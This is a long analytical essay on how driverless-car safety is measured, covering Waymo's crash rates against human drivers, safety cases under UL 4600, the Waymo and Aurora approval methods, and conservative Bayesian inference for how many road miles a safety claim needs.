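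There may have been a third fatal crash, because Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death. If all three were fatal, the 6 percent would become 15. The benchmark of six expected fatal crashes is also uncertain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. If human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on slow streets, six is too high.

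With no further fatal crash, Waymo would have passed this test at about 286 million miles, probably within weeks of the end of June. In August, a car in Dallas knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo's published comparison does not yet cover Dallas, but if that crash counts, the requirement rises to about 350 million miles.

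If Waymo's count leaves out the crashes it did not cause, the human count should too. The exclusion would bring Waymo's count to zero and lower the upper limit on its rate to 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the current human rate. But if human drivers were to blame in half of their fatal crashes, their rate would also fall to 1.1, and Waymo's advantage would disappear.

Waymo also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence that the system avoids fatal mistakes that people make, but they cannot show how often it would make fatal mistakes of its own.

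### Other fleets

IIHS says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that nobody can know how often other companies' driverless cars crash, because companies have to report crashes but not miles. Its researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, and 10 for Zoox, some of them with a human supervisor on board. A safe fleet that drove a lot could have as many crashes as a dangerous one that drove very little, so these counts don't show how safe either fleet was.

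Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The IIHS researchers judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 22 percent of its driverless crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. There were too few crashes for this difference to mean much, and the percentages don't measure crashes per mile.

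Until comparable data are available, Waymo's results are not evidence about other companies' cars. A fair comparison with Tesla's robotaxis would need Tesla's driverless miles by city and a list of the crashes that occurred during those miles. Miles with a supervising driver are no substitute, because they reflect the combined performance of the person and the software. The US reporting order does not cover fleets in China, so comparing those with Waymo would require Chinese crash and mileage records and a benchmark of Chinese drivers on the same streets.

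### Objections to the comparison

Critics want more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo, according to Quartz (2026), summarizing the Los Angeles Times. Waymo replies that its crash counts come from mandatory federal reports, that it publishes the files needed to reproduce its results, and that journals have reviewed its methods. The IIHS study adds some independence because its authors classified the crashes themselves, but they still had to use Waymo's mileage, and two of them had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Legally requiring companies to report mileage would do more to make evaluation independent than another paper would.

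Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the safety bar set by human drivers "way too low". Waymo answers that a comparison with the average driver, including drunk and exhausted ones, shows what its cars change about today's roads. It adds that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo does compare its software with an attentive driver when it tests how well its cars avoid collisions. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and add that beating human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe". I agree with them, and a regulator that wants to hold fleets to the standard of an attentive driver will need evidence other than crash rates.

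Empty cars can lower the injury count, because a crash cannot injure people who are not there. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty. Of those 31 cars, 6 were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. The same proportional increase in Waymo's own figures would lower its 82 percent reduction to about 75 percent. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82 percent. Empty seats therefore seem to explain only a small part of the result.

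Miles driven without passengers also add traffic. But at Waymo's reported injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

Another complaint is that the totals mix many versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyze. More than 80 percent of the miles were driven after 2024, so the record is mostly recent, but the average can still hide one bad update, as it can with disengagements.

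Crash rates also miss dangerous behavior that doesn't cause a crash. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

David Harkey, president of the insurers' institute IIHS, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". His main objection is that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The 2025 change to the reporting rules brought the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, which should spare researchers many trivial reports. Teoh and colleagues also want one record per crash, standard injury codes and monthly mileage for each city, because three people reading hundreds of crash accounts cannot keep up with a fleet that now drives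 about 50 million miles every three months.

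## How a safety case is built and what road miles do in it

Crash records cover only the software that was driving and the streets it drove on. A company opening a robotaxi service in a new city has no crash record there, so its safety case has to rely on other evidence. Each safety case applies to one use in one environment, so a case for robotaxis in Phoenix does not cover the same cars on icy streets in Boston.

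### A small case for one city

Suppose a company wants to run 200 robotaxis in a mid-sized city. Its top claim might be that the service is acceptably safe on the city's surface streets at up to 40 mph, day and night, except in snow and heavy rain. The company also has to define "acceptably safe", perhaps as injuring fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets and hitting no more than 10 pedestrians per 100 million miles. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have had about 34 pedestrian-injury crashes over that distance.

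The company then divides the top claim by hazard. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* that Waymo separates three kinds of hazard: those built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot, those in the way it drives, and those in running the service. The invented case below has at least one sub-claim of each kind.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
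|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors have no blind spot that could hide a child | Measurements of sensor coverage | The sensors stay clean and aligned | Mud covers a corner sensor |
| The car very rarely hits a pedestrian who steps into the road | Simulations and track tests | Pedestrians step out about once every 1,000 miles | Simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones |
| The car reaches a safe stop after a crash | Track tests with staged crashes | Pulling over is safer than stopping at once | Someone is trapped under the car |
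| Remote staff can help a car that is stuck | Training records and timed drills | Few cars need help at once | A power cut turns off the city's traffic lights |

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes defeaters that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. If the car hits a dummy on the test track, that rebuts the pedestrian claim by providing evidence against it. If the simulated pedestrians are too easy to detect, that undercuts the claim, because the simulations no longer show that the car is safe, even though it may be. Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the top claim has no support until the company has refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

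Engineers often draw such a case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe it as a tree with the top claim, or goal, at its root. A strategy, here "argue over each hazard", explains how the goal is split into smaller goals, and the splitting continues until evidence directly supports each of the lowest goals. Claims-arguments-evidence is a similar notation with more space for explaining why the evidence supports a claim. For the pedestrian claim, that explanation would multiply how often people step out by how often the car then fails to avoid them.

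### What road miles contribute

Suppose the company estimates from the simulations and track tests that the car has a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian who steps out. If a pedestrian steps out once every 1,000 miles, the car would hit one about once in 20 million miles, or five times in 100 million, which is half the company's limit.

Road miles can test the assumption about how often people step out. Over 100,000 miles with a safety driver, the company should see about 100 encounters, give or take 20. If it sees 300, the predicted rate rises to 15 collisions per 100 million miles, which is above the limit of 10, and the claim fails before the service carries any passengers. Testing that limit directly would take 30 million miles without hitting anyone.

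The shortcut works because encounters are common, but the 1-in-20,000 figure still needs evidence. Showing it with 95 percent confidence takes about 60,000 encounters without a collision, and the car would have to drive 60 million miles to meet that many pedestrians. Most of the encounters therefore have to be simulated, and the claim depends on how closely the simulated pedestrians resemble real ones.

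A long driving record can also support the top claim directly, with far fewer intermediate assumptions. For example, the IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers. Engineers can use conservative Bayesian inference, which updates partial prior beliefs with test results, to work out how much a record from other cities should add to their existing confidence.

After release, road miles can show that a claim was wrong. If each of the 200 cars drives 140 miles a day, the fleet covers about 10 million miles in a year, and the expected number of pedestrian collisions is 0.5. If that estimate were right, the chance of three or more collisions in the year would be only 1.4 percent, so three collisions would give the company good reason to reject it.

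A single event can disprove a claim about what the car should do in every case. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while rolling to the curb, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, but this case showed that it is not always safer than stopping at once, regardless of how many earlier crashes had ended well.

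### UL 4600 and its indicators

UL 4600 is the main standard for judging such safety cases, and it covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current edition also covers trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Much of the standard is a long list of topics for the safety case to address, graded from mandatory to recommended, and pitfalls to avoid.

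UL states that its UL 4600 standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. Whoever writes the safety case therefore defines what "safe" means in it, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out. Two companies could follow UL 4600 equally carefully while one accepted twice as many injuries per mile as the other.

UL 4600 requires companies to keep checking the safety case with safety performance indicators, each of which attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the case. A robotaxi company could track how often pedestrians step out in front of its cars and set the threshold at two per 1,000 miles, the point at which the predicted collision rate would reach its limit. Ratiu and colleagues note that crossing a threshold means the claim is false, but staying below it does not prove the claim true. These encounters could stay at one per 1,000 miles while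 a software update made the car worse at detecting people at night.

Some indicators, such as injuries, measure harm after it has happened, while others, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, can give a warning beforehand. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on injury counts alone. It also requires companies to link each measurement to the system version that produced it, which would help address the complaint that fleet totals mix many software versions.

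When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company can slow the cars down, keep them off certain streets or ground the fleet. Ratiu and colleagues warn that the response may come too late, and that nobody can guarantee in advance that a set of indicators covers everything important. They also propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a car injures someone and no indicator lower in the tree has crossed its threshold, the company knows its warning system has a gap.

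### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the case itself. The case's top goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition of safety in industry standards. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo writes its arguments in tables instead of drawing trees. For each test method, Waymo has to show that the acceptance criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the car meets it.

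One such method, from Waymo, compares the software with a model of an attentive driver in simulated conflicts that other road users start. The software has to do at least as well as the model across groups of scenarios. The method does not cover conflicts that Waymo's own car starts, so other methods have to address those.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases new software or enters new territory. Only one is mainly about predicted crash rates, and three others draw on crash rates.

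| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Use of crash rates per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether engineers have found and reduced hazards | None |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful attacks would be | None |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its requirements | None |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Performance in conflicts that others start | None |
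| 5. Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes by severity, against human drivers | Main measure |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Estimated contribution to crashes |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | None; uses rates of violations |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists and others | Crash rates with these groups |
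| 9. High severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury | None |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug | None |
| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behavior | Benchmarks for grading risks |
| 12. Field safety | Monitoring and response after release | None |

For the fifth criterion, Waymo combines real crashes and near misses from testing and earlier service with simulations of how such events could have gone differently. It uses these to predict new software's crash rate before the software carries passengers. The prediction depends on the simulator and on older software behaving enough like the new version, so Waymo compares the predicted rate with actual performance after release.

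Approval also determines how many miles the fleet may drive, in which cities, and how quickly the new software spreads through it. These limits are useful when a prediction might be wrong. In the invented city, a cap of 10 million miles would limit expected pedestrian collisions to 0.5 if the estimate were right, and to five if the true rate were ten times higher.

The people responsible for each method at Waymo report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board weighs the twelve results together without a formula, and no criterion has automatic priority, though single events have blocked releases in the past. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but not what result would stop a launch.

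### Aurora's tree of claims

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, has published more of its argument. Its top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". The five sub-claims under it are that the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, fail safely, improve continuously and withstand threats such as cyberattacks, and that the company is trustworthy. In its slides, Aurora (2024) counts 460 claims under these headings, 239 of them about normal driving.

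Aurora selects the claims that apply to a given use. For example, it needs claims about hiring and training operators only for trucks that have a human operator. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that the company must complete the relevant case before a driverless launch. A complete case can still include failed tests, because the company's Safety Review Board may accept a risk that engineers have not removed.

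The report gives hard braking as an example of a safety performance indicator. One hard stop may have prevented a crash, but a rising rate of hard braking suggests something has changed and engineers should investigate. Road miles can also miss rare situations. According to the report, Aurora's trucks had never encountered some of the rarest pedestrian positions on public roads, so the company uses closed test tracks to collect data on people lying in the lane.

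Aurora used simulation to recreate fatal truck crashes from 2018 to 2022 on the route between Dallas and Houston. Its system avoided the crash in all 29 cases where it could have replaced the driver who started the conflict. Even if those cases were a random sample and the simulations were perfect, 29 successes could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 percent at 95 percent confidence.

Aurora's claims are easier to inspect than Waymo's, but the public does not have the full evidence behind them. Waymo has published far more evidence about what happened after its cars went into service.

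### Can a company argue against itself?

In a 2020 white paper, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticized safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues accept that this criticism may apply to Waymo's safety case. In response, they add two columns to the argument tables, one for limitations and one for counterarguments. The people who write the case are also separate from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

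These measures help with doubts that somebody at the company has thought of, but much less when the people writing the safety case and the engineers share an assumption, such as that pedestrians cross at crosswalks. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down why the company dismissed each defeater, so that an outsider can check the reasoning. It also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which can make an argument look well tested when it is not.

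Another criticism is that a verdict like Waymo's comes without a number, so nobody can tell how likely it is to be wrong. At BMW, Werling and colleagues measure the uncertainties in each hazard scenario and run simulations to estimate the total remaining risk. That is probably much easier for their system, which drives only in motorway traffic jams. Waymo's researchers say a complete numerical total is not currently achievable for a system as complex as theirs, and *Defeater Cards* warns that companies can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigor.

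Neither reply is a good reason to keep the individual targets private, though both are reasonable. A company can publish the crash rate that would stop a release without claiming to know how likely its whole argument is to be sound. Waymo's researchers want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks first. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus even on how to build a safety case.

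Outside audits partly address the problem of developers judging themselves. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed its safety case policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the program followed an international standard and industry guidance. This is evidence of an orderly process, but a developer can follow such a process and still approve a car against a weak safety target.

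Edge Case (2026), a safety consultancy, examined the content of Aurora's case as well. It spent three months reviewing the structure, checked a sample of claims that it chose itself, and concluded that the evidence supported them. Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though the firm says the executive does not select projects or influence reports. The announcement does not give the sample size or list any claims that fell short. An authority with the legal power to demand the evidence would be more independent than either auditor.

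### Is a better average enough?

Even an honest safety case can be built around the wrong goal. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that causing less harm per mile than human drivers is necessary but not sufficient. Koopman imagines that driverless cars replace all human drivers and cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Hardly anyone would call those cars acceptably safe, even though the average harm per mile would be far lower.

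Koopman therefore wants a set of separate requirements, where doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another. The cars should do no more harm on average than human drivers and should avoid crashes as well as a competent professional would. They should not shift risk onto any identifiable group, break traffic rules without good reason, or have defects that would justify a recall. They should never drive in a way that would be negligent in a person. Koopman (2024) regards statistics as irrelevant to this last requirement, since a driver who runs someone over cannot use years of careful driving as a defence.

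Streetsblog USA reports that a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica this year. One crash does not establish a pattern, but under Koopman's approach a regulator would count several more like it against the fleet, even if the fleet's overall crash rate kept falling.

Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* takes the opposing view that what matters is whether the cars are safer than people, who are "the control group". More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and on this view delaying a safer fleet would mean more deaths. Koopman does not ask for perfection either. Waymo's researchers say that choosing between average crash rates and good behavior in individual situations is a "false choice". Their criteria include separate checks on traffic rules, vulnerable road users and severe crashes.

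The remaining disagreement is about a fleet that does much better than human drivers on average but fails one of the other requirements. If nobody could fix the fault in Koopman's example, keeping the cars off the road would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year, which is very hard to defend. But there are usually other options. A company whose cars pass stopped school buses can keep them off the road during school runs while engineers correct the software, and lose little of the benefit. Koopman's requirements are most convincing for faults like this, which a company would have no reason to fix if it were judged only on its average.

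Checking the risk to particular groups of road users takes more evidence than checking the average risk. Waymo's record shows no sign that risk has shifted onto pedestrians as a whole. But suppose wheelchair users, a smaller group, are involved in one in 50 crashes that injure pedestrians. Over Waymo's miles, human drivers would have had about two of these crashes involving wheelchair users, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 16 percent chance of having none. For groups that small, the evidence has to come mostly from track tests and simulations.

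## Adding road miles to prior confidence with conservative Bayesian inference

Before a driverless car carries its first passenger, its developer has usually verified the backup systems, run simulations and tested the car on a track. The clean-record test requires 275 million miles no matter how much confidence in the car that work justifies.

Bayesian inference can take the earlier work into account. An assessor first writes down a prior, the probability of each possible death rate given everything known before the road test. Each mile without a death then shifts a little probability from the high rates to the low ones. The updated probabilities, called the posterior, give the probability that the car meets its target.

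### Why the shape of the prior matters

A full prior gives a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody has the evidence to do that, so some of the probabilities are guesses. These guesses can determine the result when there have been no deaths or only one or two, though plenty of data would outweigh them.

Suppose two assessors are both 90 percent confident that a car has at most 1.09 × 10<sup>-10</sup> deaths per mile, a hundredth of the human rate in RAND's example. They disagree only about how dangerous the car is if it misses this target. The first thinks it would be about as dangerous as a human driver, and the second thinks it would be ten times as dangerous. Neither has any evidence for this guess. The car then drives 69 million miles without a death. A car that matched human drivers would have a 47 percent chance of doing that, so the first assessor's doubt that the car meets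 the target falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. A car ten times as dangerous would have a chance of about 1 in 1,900, so the second assessor's doubt falls to 0.006 percent. The first assessor now has more than 800 times as much doubt as the second, although both saw the same test.

Textbooks offer standard priors for people who don't want to choose their own. Under the uniform prior, every rate from zero to one death per mile is equally likely, which means being 99 percent sure that the car kills someone at least once every 100 miles. With no deaths, this prior leads to the same 275 million miles as the classical test. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on very low rates, requires only about 176 million.

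Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the assumed shape of a prior can affect the number of tests required. In one example, software has to be 99 percent likely to handle its next 46 tasks correctly. Under a uniform prior, it must first pass 4,602 tests without a failure. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior that fits those probabilities, the software must pass 46,861 tests, about ten times as many, and the difference is due entirely to no longer assuming the uniform prior's smooth shape.

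### Three beliefs instead of a curve

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses the least favorable prior that fits them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Zhao and colleagues applied it to driverless cars and extended it to records that include deaths.

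In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor states a target rate e that the engineers tried to reach, the confidence t that the engineers succeeded, and a lower limit on any vehicle's rate. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. They proved that the prior giving the least confidence in a claimed bound p, higher than e, puts all its probability on two rates.

For a record without deaths, the worst prior puts all of t at e, because among cars that meet the target, those that only just meet it are the least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − t right next to p, because among cars worse than p, those that are only slightly worse are the most likely to pass the test by luck. It puts nothing between e and p, because a car in that range would satisfy the claim and help the company.

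The required mileage follows from the odds. Before the test, the odds that the car is good are t to 1 − t. A good car has a chance of about exp(−ne) of driving n miles without a death, and a bad one has a chance of about exp(−np). A clean record therefore multiplies the odds by exp(n(p − e)). To reach confidence c, the odds must rise to c to 1 − c, which gives

n = ln[c(1 − t) / ((1 − c)t)] / (p − e).

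Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, e at a hundredth of that, and c at 95 percent. The table gives their results for 10 and 90 percent prior confidence, and values from the same formula for three other levels.

| Prior confidence t | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

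To reach 95 percent confidence, an assessor who starts with even odds needs almost exactly the classical mileage. One who starts at 90 percent needs a quarter of it, because the odds only have to go from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1. In that case most of the final confidence comes from the prior, and the road test adds little because a car no safer than human drivers would pass it almost half the time.

A more ambitious target hardly reduces the mileage. Lowering the target from a hundred times as safe as human drivers to ten times raises the requirement only from 69 to 76 million miles, if the assessor is 90 percent confident in either case that the car meets the target. A company that wants to show its car is as safe as human drivers should therefore argue for the tenfold target, which is much easier to defend.

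### Claims tighter than the target

Proving a bound close to the target takes a very large number of miles, because p − e becomes tiny. At 90 percent prior confidence, proving a bound 10 percent above the hundredfold target takes 68 billion death-free miles, compared with 25 billion in the classical test.

No number of miles can support a bound below e. The assessor has said only that the rate is probably no higher than e, and a rate of exactly e would fit that statement. The worst prior consistent with it therefore puts no probability below e, and a clean record cannot raise a probability of zero. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the assessor gave no reason to believe the rate is lower. An assessor who has such a reason can state it as a further belief and get a less pessimistic result.

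### What one death does

The method gives far less favorable results once somebody has died. This table compares it with the alternatives at 95 percent confidence for three combinations of deaths and claimed bound, with death rates given per 100 million miles.

| Method | No deaths, bound of 1.09 | One death, bound of 0.412 | 43 deaths, bound of 0.872 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 million | 243 million | 4.97 billion |
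| Uniform prior | 275 million | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 176 million | 948 million | 6.33 billion |
| CBI, t = 90% | 69 million | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The classical figures of 243 million and 4.97 billion miles are for an easier claim than the Bayesian rows. One death in 243 million miles is an observed rate of 0.412 per 100 million, and RAND's test checks whether that is convincingly below the human rate of 1.09. The Bayesian rows are for the claim that the true rate is below 0.412. A classical test of that claim would take 1.15 billion miles, the same as under the uniform prior. After one death, CBI therefore requires about 3.4 times as many miles as a classical test of the same claim, not sixteen times as many.

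Most of that extra mileage comes from the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10<sup>-15</sup> deaths per mile to allow for disasters such as a burst tire on a highway. The worst prior after a death moves all of t from the target down to the floor. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death becomes overwhelming evidence that the car misses the target.

Suppose a company has driven its 69 million miles when somebody dies. It attributes the death to bad luck, leaves the car unchanged and asks to keep driving until it can again claim to match human drivers. With the floor at 10<sup>-15</sup>, it needs 1.56 billion miles in total. A floor of 10<sup>-12</sup> would reduce that to 921 million, and a floor of 10<sup>-10</sup> to 504 million, not far above the classical 435 million. If the floor were zero, no amount of further driving would be enough. The floor makes no difference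 until somebody dies, so an assessor could easily choose it without much thought.

A floor of 10<sup>-15</sup> is much too low for a count that includes crashes other people cause. If every car in America were that safe, the country would have about one road death every 300 years. Even a car stopped at a red light can be hit by a speeding driver, as a Waymo car was in San Francisco.

The three beliefs can fit real data badly, as they do with Waymo's record. In the classical test, the two known fatal crashes leave Waymo just short of 95 percent confidence that its fatal crash rate is below the human rate. CBI guarantees practically zero confidence in the same claim when the prior confidence is 90 percent in a rate one hundredth of the human rate and the floor is 10<sup>-15</sup>.

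That result arises because the worst-case prior puts no probability between the target and the human rate, although two fatal crashes in 271 million miles suggest a rate in that range. It is not evidence that the cars are dangerous. An assessor can avoid the problem by stating before the test how likely the rate is to fall in the middle range. Suppose an assessor had been 80 percent sure that the rate lay between 0.2 and 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and had given a 10 percent chance that it was above the human rate of 2.2. The same record would then guarantee about 94 percent confidence, whatever the assessor thought about the other rates.

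A less detailed failure log can lead to a more optimistic assessment. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a runtime monitor that can either miss a danger or step in when nothing is wrong. If the log records only that the monitor failed once, enough failure-free operation can restore the assessor's confidence. If the log also gives the type of failure, and the assessor has set a floor only for the two types combined, confidence drops to zero and stays there. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a good monitor that makes nearly all its mistakes of the other type. Separate floors for misses and false alarms solve the problem, but the assessor needs evidence for each.

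### A different question has a different worst prior

Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one question can produce optimistic answers to other questions, even though reusing it may seem safely pessimistic.

Suppose prior confidence that the car is safer than human drivers was 90 percent, and it has since driven 10 million miles without a death. The guaranteed confidence is now 91 percent. A regulator might instead want the expected death rate, averaged over all the rates the assessor considers possible. The worst prior for that question puts the remaining 10 percent of the probability at about ten deaths per 100 million miles. A car that dangerous would still have a 35 percent chance of driving 10 million miles without a death, and it would kill far more people than a car just above the human rate. The expected rate could therefore be as high as 0.40 deaths per 100 million miles,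 compared with 0.11 under the prior used for the confidence figure.

The assessor could also make the opposite mistake and use the second prior to answer the first question. Confidence would then be 96 percent, and the car would pass a 95 percent requirement after 10 million miles when it should have had to drive 69 million.

With these numbers, the two questions can also lead to very different decisions. At 90 percent prior confidence, the expected death rate falls below the human rate after about 4 million clean miles, and at 50 percent after about 26 million. This is far short of 95 percent confidence that the car is safer, but it may be enough to justify a small service. Before any driving, almost all of the expected risk comes from the chance that the safety claim is wrong. In an example from Strigini (2025), engineers are 90 percent sure that a system has a mishap in only one mission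 out of ten million. If the remaining 10 percent is the chance that the rate is one in a hundred, the expected risk is about one in a thousand, 10,000 times worse than the claim. A modest amount of clean operation rules out the worst of those possibilities.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a staged rollout on this basis, in which each period of safe operation supports the next expansion. In an example in Strigini's slides, one vehicle-year without a mishap gives enough confidence for five more, and those six give enough for another thirty. The developer could still turn out to be badly wrong, but with fewer cars on the road.

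### When clean miles stop helping

The formula assumes that each mile is an independent test. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for an assessor who doubts that the miles are independent. They found that, as failure-free miles accumulate, confidence in the car can eventually fall.

A car may go a long time without a recorded failure for reasons other than being safe. The routes may have been easy, or the people checking the logs may have missed failures. As the miles accumulate, even a very good car becomes increasingly unlikely to have had no failures, while an unrepresentative test would keep producing failure-free miles indefinitely. In this model, an assessor who is 90 percent confident that the car meets the target, but gives a 5 percent chance to the miles being positively correlated, cannot reach more than 94.7 percent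 confidence however many miles the fleet drives.

A few failures can help, since they show that the test can produce them. If there are none, more driving on the same routes does not remove the doubt about whether it can. The company has to show separately that its routes resemble the ones the public will use and that it would notice a failure.

### Where prior confidence comes from

The number of road miles required depends on the prior confidence, t. A company that can justify a t of 95 percent needs no road miles, while one that can justify only 80 percent needs 144 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing t on verified safety subsystems, simulation and the record of similar systems.

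The safety subsystem is the simple backup that brings the car to a safe stop, and conventional verification can make engineers fairly confident that it has no faults. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, proposes using confidence in such a claim as an input to CBI.

However, confidence in the backup is not the same as confidence in the car. Strigini notes that a perfect backup is less likely in more complex surroundings, partly because engineers have to trade missed dangers against false alarms. How much the backup helps also depends on which dangerous situations the main software creates. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that the backup has no faults, and 90 percent sure that a faultless backup would be enough to meet the target. In the worst case the two doubts add up to 15 percent, so t is 85 percent and the company needs 112 million miles.

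Simulation can supply any number of miles. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. If the simulator were perfect, 204 million simulated miles without a death would raise an assessor's confidence from 50 to 90 percent. But if there were a 10 percent chance that the simulator leaves out whatever makes the car dangerous, even an infinite number of simulated miles could not raise that confidence above 91 percent, because a dangerous car would pass every time in such a simulator. Past a certain point, the company gains more from checking the simulator against real roads than from running it longer.

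The record of similar systems is the weakest source of prior confidence for a target this strict. Under the simple rule for track records that Littlewood and Strigini used, eight earlier systems would all need to have met the target to justify 90 percent confidence in a new one. Showing that even one of them had met a target of 1.09 × 10<sup>-10</sup> takes 27.5 billion death-free miles, about a hundred times what Waymo has driven. If the target were a tenfold improvement, it would take 2.75 billion miles, which a large fleet might eventually manage. Even in established industries, safety assessments made before operation can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

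Someone still has to turn this evidence into a number. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal interviews with experts, which make the judgment easier to inspect but do not uncover a correct value. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports significant doubt among practitioners that a safety case can yield a reliable absolute probability. Strigini said in 2021 that prior claims strong enough to make up for the shortage of road miles were "not commonly believable as of now". An assessor should therefore report the required mileage for a range of values of t. If experts disagree over whether t is 80 or 90 percent, the assessor should report a range of 69 to 144 million miles.

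### Counting the same miles twice

The formula works only if the prior confidence t doesn't already reflect the miles counted in n. Suppose a company's safety team says it is 90 percent confident, partly because the fleet has just driven 69 million miles without a death. Entering 90 percent and 69 million miles into the formula gives 95 percent, but this counts the miles twice. If they raised the team's confidence to 90 percent, it must have been 81 percent before the test. The correct confidence is still 90 percent, so the remaining doubt is 10 percent, twice the calculated 5 percent.

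In practice the overlap is harder to see. Waymo's crash predictions for new software, for example, already draw on its fleet's real crashes. An assessor who used such a prediction to set t and then added the same fleet's crash record would count some of the evidence twice. The simplest protection is to fix t in writing, with a list of the evidence supporting it, before the first mile that will count toward n. This also stops a company from choosing t after seeing how many miles it has driven.

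### Building the estimate from components

CBI gives the whole car one failure rate without modelling its parts. A Bayesian network instead links the probabilities of individual events, such as a sensor missing a pedestrian, to calculate how likely they are to end in a crash. Werling and colleagues use one for their three-sensor example.

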